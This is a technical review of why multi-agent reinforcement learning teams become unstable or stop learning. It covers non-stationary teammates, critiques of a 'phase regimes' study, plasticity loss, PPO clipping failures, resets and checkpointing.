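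PPO avoids most stale experience by discarding its data after each round of updates, but its critic can still be out of date. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed. The agent observes only the change in reward, so its update may wrongly attribute that change to its own last action.

*A Survey on DRL based UAV Communications and Networking* (2025) describes two repairs for the buffer. One weights each stored step by the current probability of the teammates' actions divided by their probability when the step was stored. In the doorway, an old step in which robot 2 went gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and one in which it waited gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. This gives the correct value of 0 for going, but the estimate is noisy because the few steps in which robot 2 went carry half the total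 weight. With more teammates, the ratios multiply and the estimate gets noisier. The other repair stores the training iteration with each step, so that the network can learn how values depended on it.

### Grid teams that gather and fall apart

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learners to walk to a single goal on square grids 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide. The number of agents ranged from 1/32 to 1/2 of the number of cells. Without the largest and densest combination, there were 19 settings with 2 to 288 agents, each run on 50 seeds for up to 1,500 episodes. An agent could stay put or step in one of four directions. It lost 0.005 per step and earned 1 for reaching the goal. A test episode counted as a success only if every agent arrived.

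The second measure was a stability index,

$$S = 1 - \frac{v}{v_{\max}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the Q-learning error $\delta$ during training and $v_{\max}$ is the largest variance in any setting. The idea is that an agent whose teammates keep changing will keep mispredicting its rewards.

Success and stability were high on small, sparse grids. Success fell towards zero as the grids got more crowded, and at a fixed density it also fell with grid size. Yamaguchi divides the settings into coordinated, fragile and jammed regimes. The fragile regime is the closest to a team that learns to move and then stops. Sixteen agents on the 16-cell grid learned to arrive together and continued to do so, while 18 agents on the 24-cell grid repeatedly learned this and lost it. In the jammed settings, coordination did not recover. Yamaguchi doesn't report how far the agents travelled, so we can't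 tell whether jammed agents stood still, jittered or blocked each other's way.

### Are these regimes phases?

The data support the claim that success is rarer on larger and more crowded grids, but not Yamaguchi's stronger claim that the regimes are like phases of matter.

 The boundary between "high" and "low" on each measure is the 60th percentile of the same 19 settings. Barring ties, eight settings would therefore count as high even if all 19 had gone badly. The fragile regime consists of the settings near the point where the two thresholds meet, with success rate $C$ and thresholds $\tau_C$ and $\tau_S$:

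$$d = \sqrt{(C-\tau_C)^2 + (S-\tau_S)^2} < 0.4$$

On a map of $d$, Yamaguchi finds a double ridge between the coordinated and jammed regions. But any gradual path from good settings to bad ones that passes close to that point must cross the line $d = 0.4$ twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. A better test for a phase transition would be whether the change gets sharper as the grid grows, as it does in physical systems.

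The main text and the appendix contradict each other on the stability index $S$. The main text says that jammed settings have a low $S$, which means a high variance. The appendix says that the variance was larger on the small grids and stayed small, often nearly flat, in jammed settings on the large ones. Prediction errors also have causes other than teammates. In *Novelty-Gated Experience Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kota, Fan and colleagues warn that a high error in teams can reflect both what an agent has yet to learn and plain noise, without separating the two.

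The success rate may be biased against large teams. An episode ends once the team's total reward reaches 0.8 per agent. In 17 of the 19 settings, a fast team can reach that total before its last member arrives. If the test episodes follow the same rule, those that end this way count as failures. The two exceptions are the teams of two and four agents on the smallest grid, where Yamaguchi found coordination.

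Finally, the "independent" learners share one network and one replay buffer and differ only by an identifier in their input, so every update changes all the agents at once.

### What the identifiers do

Yamaguchi also ran the two smaller grids without the identifiers, using 25 seeds. The error variance stayed low and success no longer depended on density, but the coordinated regime also disappeared. The gradients were often several times larger. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the drift in the environments tested.

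This goes too far, because the argument relies on a measure of how much each agent's effective transitions differ from the average agent's, which is zero by definition when the agents are identical. Their shared policy still changes during training, so $\pi_{-i}^t$ in the formula above still depends on $t$, and the environment still shifts for every agent. The test also left out the fragile example on the 24-cell grid. Removing the identifiers removed the coordination, so they are worth keeping when designing a system.

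### Exploration in a shared network

Exploration can also undermine cooperation when agents share a network. In one study, 900 simulated agents on a 30 × 30 grid played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and all learned through one Q-network. Full cooperation is the stable outcome with the highest payoff in this game. Yet over 30 seeds per setting, the more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, even when they stopped exploring and always took the highest-valued action. Larger networks, larger replay buffers and other optimisers changed the level of cooperation but didn't stop the decline. The gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, although the value estimates never diverged.

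Each agent saw only its own last action and those of its four neighbours, five bits in total. Four cooperating neighbours could mean a stable patch of cooperation or a moment of random exploration, and the network could not tell which. When the input also included the current exploration level and the progress of training, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. This control changes only what the agents observe and works much like storing the iteration number in the replay buffer.

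A second control split the population into ten groups of 90 agents, and each group had its own network. This made the population less sensitive to exploration, and cooperation partly recovered at high exploration levels. However, the grouped agents cooperated much less overall, so the threshold for calling a run collapsed was 15% cooperation for them, compared with 55% for the single network.

These agents earned individual payoffs, so the result may not carry over to robots with a shared reward. Exploration also isn't always harmful. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports the opposite effect for two players in a game whose state depends on their choices. Those players have separate policies, which may explain part of the difference.

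### Networks that lose their capacity to learn

Even with perfectly steady teammates, a network can become worse at learning, a problem known as loss of plasticity. One sign is a growing number of dormant units. Unit $i$ in a layer of $n$ units with activations $h$ is dormant if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|h_i|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \mathbb{E}|h_k|} < 0.1$$

that is, if its average activation is less than a tenth of the layer's. Another sign is a falling feature rank, the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. A network with a rank of 2 can barely distinguish observations that call for different actions.

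Moving targets alone can cause units to go dormant and rank to fall. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, trained an image classifier and shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data. Both problems were worse than with fixed labels. They used only three seeds, but the effect matters for teams, where teammates' learning constantly moves the targets.

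The most detailed evidence comes from single-agent reinforcement learning. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, testing two kinds of network on each robot. The policy's feature rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot tests. Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the four robots. The collapse came earlier when PPO made more passes over each batch of data.

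After the collapse, nearly all the units in the last hidden layer were dead, and the policy gave the same action probabilities in every state. These were close to uniform, so the policy's entropy was high, and an engineer who watched only the entropy would think the agent was still exploring. A better check, which takes minutes, is to feed the policy very different observations and see whether its action probabilities change. In a wheeled robot with velocity commands, the same fault should produce one fixed average command, so the robot would stand still or drive in a circle, though this is an inference.

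### Why PPO's limit fails

Moalla and colleagues found that PPO's clipping, which is meant to prevent sudden policy changes, fails when the features deteriorate. Clipping limits how far a state's own update can change the policy in that state, but updates for other states can change it further.

Suppose only one unit is still alive, with an activation of 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$, and the policy chooses between two actions. If the first action's probability is 10% in $x$, it is 1.22% in $y$, because the difference between the actions' scores is twice as large there. Updates from $x$ can raise the probability in $x$ to 12% before clipping stops them. The same updates raise the probability in $y$ to 1.83%, an increase of 50%, although clipping is supposed to limit the increase to 20%. In a healthy network, updates for different states interfere much less.

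Shrinking exploration noise can also make training unstable. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analysed PPO for single agents whose commands follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the gradients grow roughly as $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of the objective as $1/\sigma^2$. Halving $\sigma$ therefore roughly quadruples the curvature and cuts the largest stable learning rate to about a quarter. With Adam, they suggest scaling the learning rate with $\sigma^2$. A step size that was safe earlier in training may thus destabilise a team that has nearly stopped exploring.

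### Resetting units

Reinitialising dormant units restores capacity but can itself cause collapses. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO for 400 million steps and changed the ground's friction every 20 million. Without resets, the share of dormant units rose faster after about 200 to 300 million steps, when returns also declined.

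Their remedy pulls each unit's incoming weights $W$ part of the way towards fresh random values $\xi$:

$$W \leftarrow (1-r)W + r\xi$$

The fraction $r$ is largest for units with small gradients. A run counted as a collapse if its return fell by at least 8,000 from an earlier peak and stayed down for 4 million steps. Partial resets had no collapses in 15 seeds, even when the threshold was lowered to 4,000. At that lower threshold, plain Adam and every method with full resets collapsed on more than 40% of seeds. At a threshold of 10,000, two of the full-reset methods also had no collapses, partly because a method with a low peak can't fall that far.

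### Capacity loss in teams

Much less evidence comes from teams. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained value-factorisation teams on a sequence of tasks and then returned them to the first one. Teams using QMIX and QPLEX failed to regain their earlier performance and did worse than teams that started from scratch with the same training budget. Forgetting the first task can't explain why they did worse than new teams, which had never learned it.

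Liu and colleagues trace the failure to stagnant units, whose gradients are small relative to their weights. These units were mainly in the mixing network, which combines the agents' values into $Q_{tot}$. They also appeared when a team trained on only one task. In a small matrix game, artificially making more units stagnant increased the errors in the learned values, so stagnation can be a cause of poor learning as well as a symptom.

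The repair replaces a stagnant unit with three: a frozen copy of it, a new trainable unit, and a frozen copy of the new unit with its output reversed. The outputs of the last two cancel at first, so the team's behaviour stays the same until the trainable unit begins to learn. This method did better than six established reset methods on QMIX and also improved MAPPO. The tests were mostly StarCraft battles with changing tasks, so they don't show that stagnant units make robots stop moving.

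Teams may also need separate checks for each agent. *PRIME* (2026) found that the share of dormant units in MAPPO's policy layers differed between agents by 5–18%, and cites earlier work in which dormant units became more common in QMIX's mixing network as teams grew. But *MEAL* (2025) trained independent PPO teams for over 10 billion steps on repeated sequences of ten tasks and found a smaller loss than single-agent studies had found. It suggests that separate output layers for each task may have protected the network.

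### Telling the causes apart

How performance falls gives a first clue to the cause. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in single agents, lost plasticity usually lowers performance gradually, while unstable value estimates can destroy it completely. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) gives an example of unstable value estimates in a four-room maze. PPO's critic began to overestimate the value of states along one wall at around iteration 50, and performance collapsed suddenly at iteration 80.

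To test whether the team stopped because of lost capacity or changing teammates, an experimenter can freeze the teammates at the last good checkpoint and train the remaining robot twice, once from its current network and once from a new one. If only the new network learns, the old one has probably lost capacity. If both learn, the changing teammates are the likelier cause. Moalla and colleagues measured capacity more directly by training each checkpoint to imitate a randomly initialised network, with the same small amount of training each time. If capacity is being lost, the remaining error should grow from one checkpoint to the next.

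### Steadier values

A critic that takes all the agents' actions as input removes part of the non-stationarity. In the doorway, going while robot 2 waits is worth 1 no matter how often robot 2 waits. Only the value of later steps still depends on the agents' changing policies. MAPPO's critic usually receives the whole state but not the chosen actions, so it lacks this advantage. This may be one reason Amato found that it performed much like independent critics.

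MAPPO also normalises the critic's targets by their running mean and standard deviation. As a team improves, its returns might rise from −0.64 to more than 1, and normalisation means the critic doesn't have to relearn their scale. Normalisation doesn't correct a wrong ranking of actions, and it can do harm once the team stands still, because the returns then hardly vary and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the noise.

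A slow target network is a delayed copy of the Q-network that supplies the next step's value, so that an error doesn't immediately feed back into its own target. It doesn't slow the changes in teammates' policies. Yamaguchi's target network moved only 0.1% of the way towards the current network at each update, a rate that takes 693 updates to get halfway, but the fragile and jammed settings still appeared.

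### Steadier policies

PPO limits how much each agent's policy changes in an update, but these changes multiply across a team. If ten agents each make their action 1.2 times as probable, the joint action becomes $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ times as probable. A clipping range that works for one agent may therefore be too wide for a team of ten.

Simultaneous updates can also lower the team's average reward when each update alone would have raised it. Suppose the penalty for both robots going through the doorway is 5, and each goes with probability 0.1. The team earns 0.13 on average, and either robot would raise this by going more often. If both increase their probability to 0.3, the average falls to −0.03. If robot 1 increases first, while robot 2 stays at 0.1, the average rises to 0.19. Robot 2's best move is then to stop going, which raises the average to 0.30.

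Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO) updates the agents in turn for this reason. When agent $i$'s turn comes, its advantage includes the changes already made by the set $U$ of agents before it:

$$\left[\prod_{j\in U} \frac{\pi_j^{\text{new}}(a_j|h_j)}{\pi_j^{\text{old}}(a_j|h_j)}\right] A(s,a)$$

When agents update sequentially, they can reuse the same batch of data, but the product of their policy ratios gets noisier as the number of agents grows. Sequential updates also need separate policies, since changing a shared network changes every agent at once. It is an open question whether these updates prevent a moving team from stopping.

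Slower policy changes give the critic more time to update its value estimates. In the four-room maze, a single agent trained with a version of PPO that evaluated each policy for longer before replacing it had less overestimation and found the optimal route. For teams, *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a related approach, learning on several timescales. If one robot learns much more slowly than another, the faster learner can adapt to a partner whose policy changes little.

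### Steadier features

Moalla and colleagues extended PPO's limit to the network's interior. They added a penalty on how far the inputs $\phi$ to the last hidden layer's units move during an update:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi_{\text{new}}(s) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s)\rVert^2$$

This kept more units active, and the collapses disappeared in the two Atari games with the most detailed results. Sharing layers between the policy and critic also helped in games with frequent rewards but hurt in a game with rare ones. A team that seldom reaches its goal is closer to the rare-reward case.

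Obando-Ceron and colleagues constrain the features directly by dividing them into groups and applying a softmax within each. Every group then sums to 1, so its features can't all be zero. In humanoid control tasks, this raised the feature rank and made learning faster. Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, is simpler to add but doesn't fully prevent plasticity loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, networks that combined it with periodic resets still lost plasticity after every reset. All of these results come from single-agent experiments.

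### Separate networks can drift too

*Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) lists extra risks to plasticity in teams, including interference between agents that share a network. Separate networks avoid that interference, but they can be unstable for other reasons.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared shared and separate weights in teams of language models. In one team, three voters answered a question and a fourth agent combined their answers. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 50.9% when the voters shared one set of weights and the combiner had its own, and at 46.5% when all four agents shared one set. The team with separate weights then declined. Because its three voters shared weights, those weights took three optimiser steps for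 each step of training, and merging these into one delayed the decline. Changing how much each role contributed to the gradient of the fully shared network made that network learn as fast and peak as high as the separate weights, but it then declined in the same way. Each setting had only one seed, but the comparison suggests that the number and size of updates matter at least as much as which agents share a network.

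### When the team is the stable one

Using more agents doesn't always make training less stable. In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared Search-r1, a single agent that plans, searches and answers in one long response, with their own system, which divides the work among five roles that share one model but have different instructions. They trained each system ten times and counted a run as collapsed if its score fell to nearly zero and never recovered.

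| Training steps | Single agent: collapsed runs | Five roles: collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 500 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the systems differ in several ways. The single agent's responses grew to over 1,000 tokens and filled up with irrelevant search results, while the roles wrote short outputs and two of them filtered the search results. The roles also received a reward after every turn, based on how much the answer had improved, while the single agent received a reward only at the end.

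Without the turn-by-turn rewards, the team's average score on questions that need several searches fell from 43.7 to 28.5. This is a large drop, but the score stayed far above zero, which suggests that the division of labour itself may contribute to stability. The evidence is weak because Chen and colleagues don't give a collapse rate for this version. The roles also work one after another on a written summary, unlike robots that move at the same time and get in each other's way.

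### Going back to a checkpoint

Regular checkpoints limit how much training is lost when a team stops moving, whatever the cause. A checkpoint should include every agent's policy, the critic, the optimiser's state and any normalisation statistics. All the agents should be restored from the same checkpoint, because an agent from one stage of training may not work well with partners from another.

Resuming with the same settings on several new seeds also helps show whether the settings are at fault. If the team stops again at about the same point each time, the settings need to change, and smaller updates or fewer passes over each batch are sensible first choices. If most of the new runs keep improving, the collapse was probably bad luck.

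The best score among a team's checkpoints overstates how good the team was. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured success rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The best will look about 3.7 points better than it is, and performance will seem to have declined since then. Zeng and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the peak on one set of problems and measuring the decline on another. For robots, running the chosen checkpoint on a hundred new test episodes serves the same purpose.
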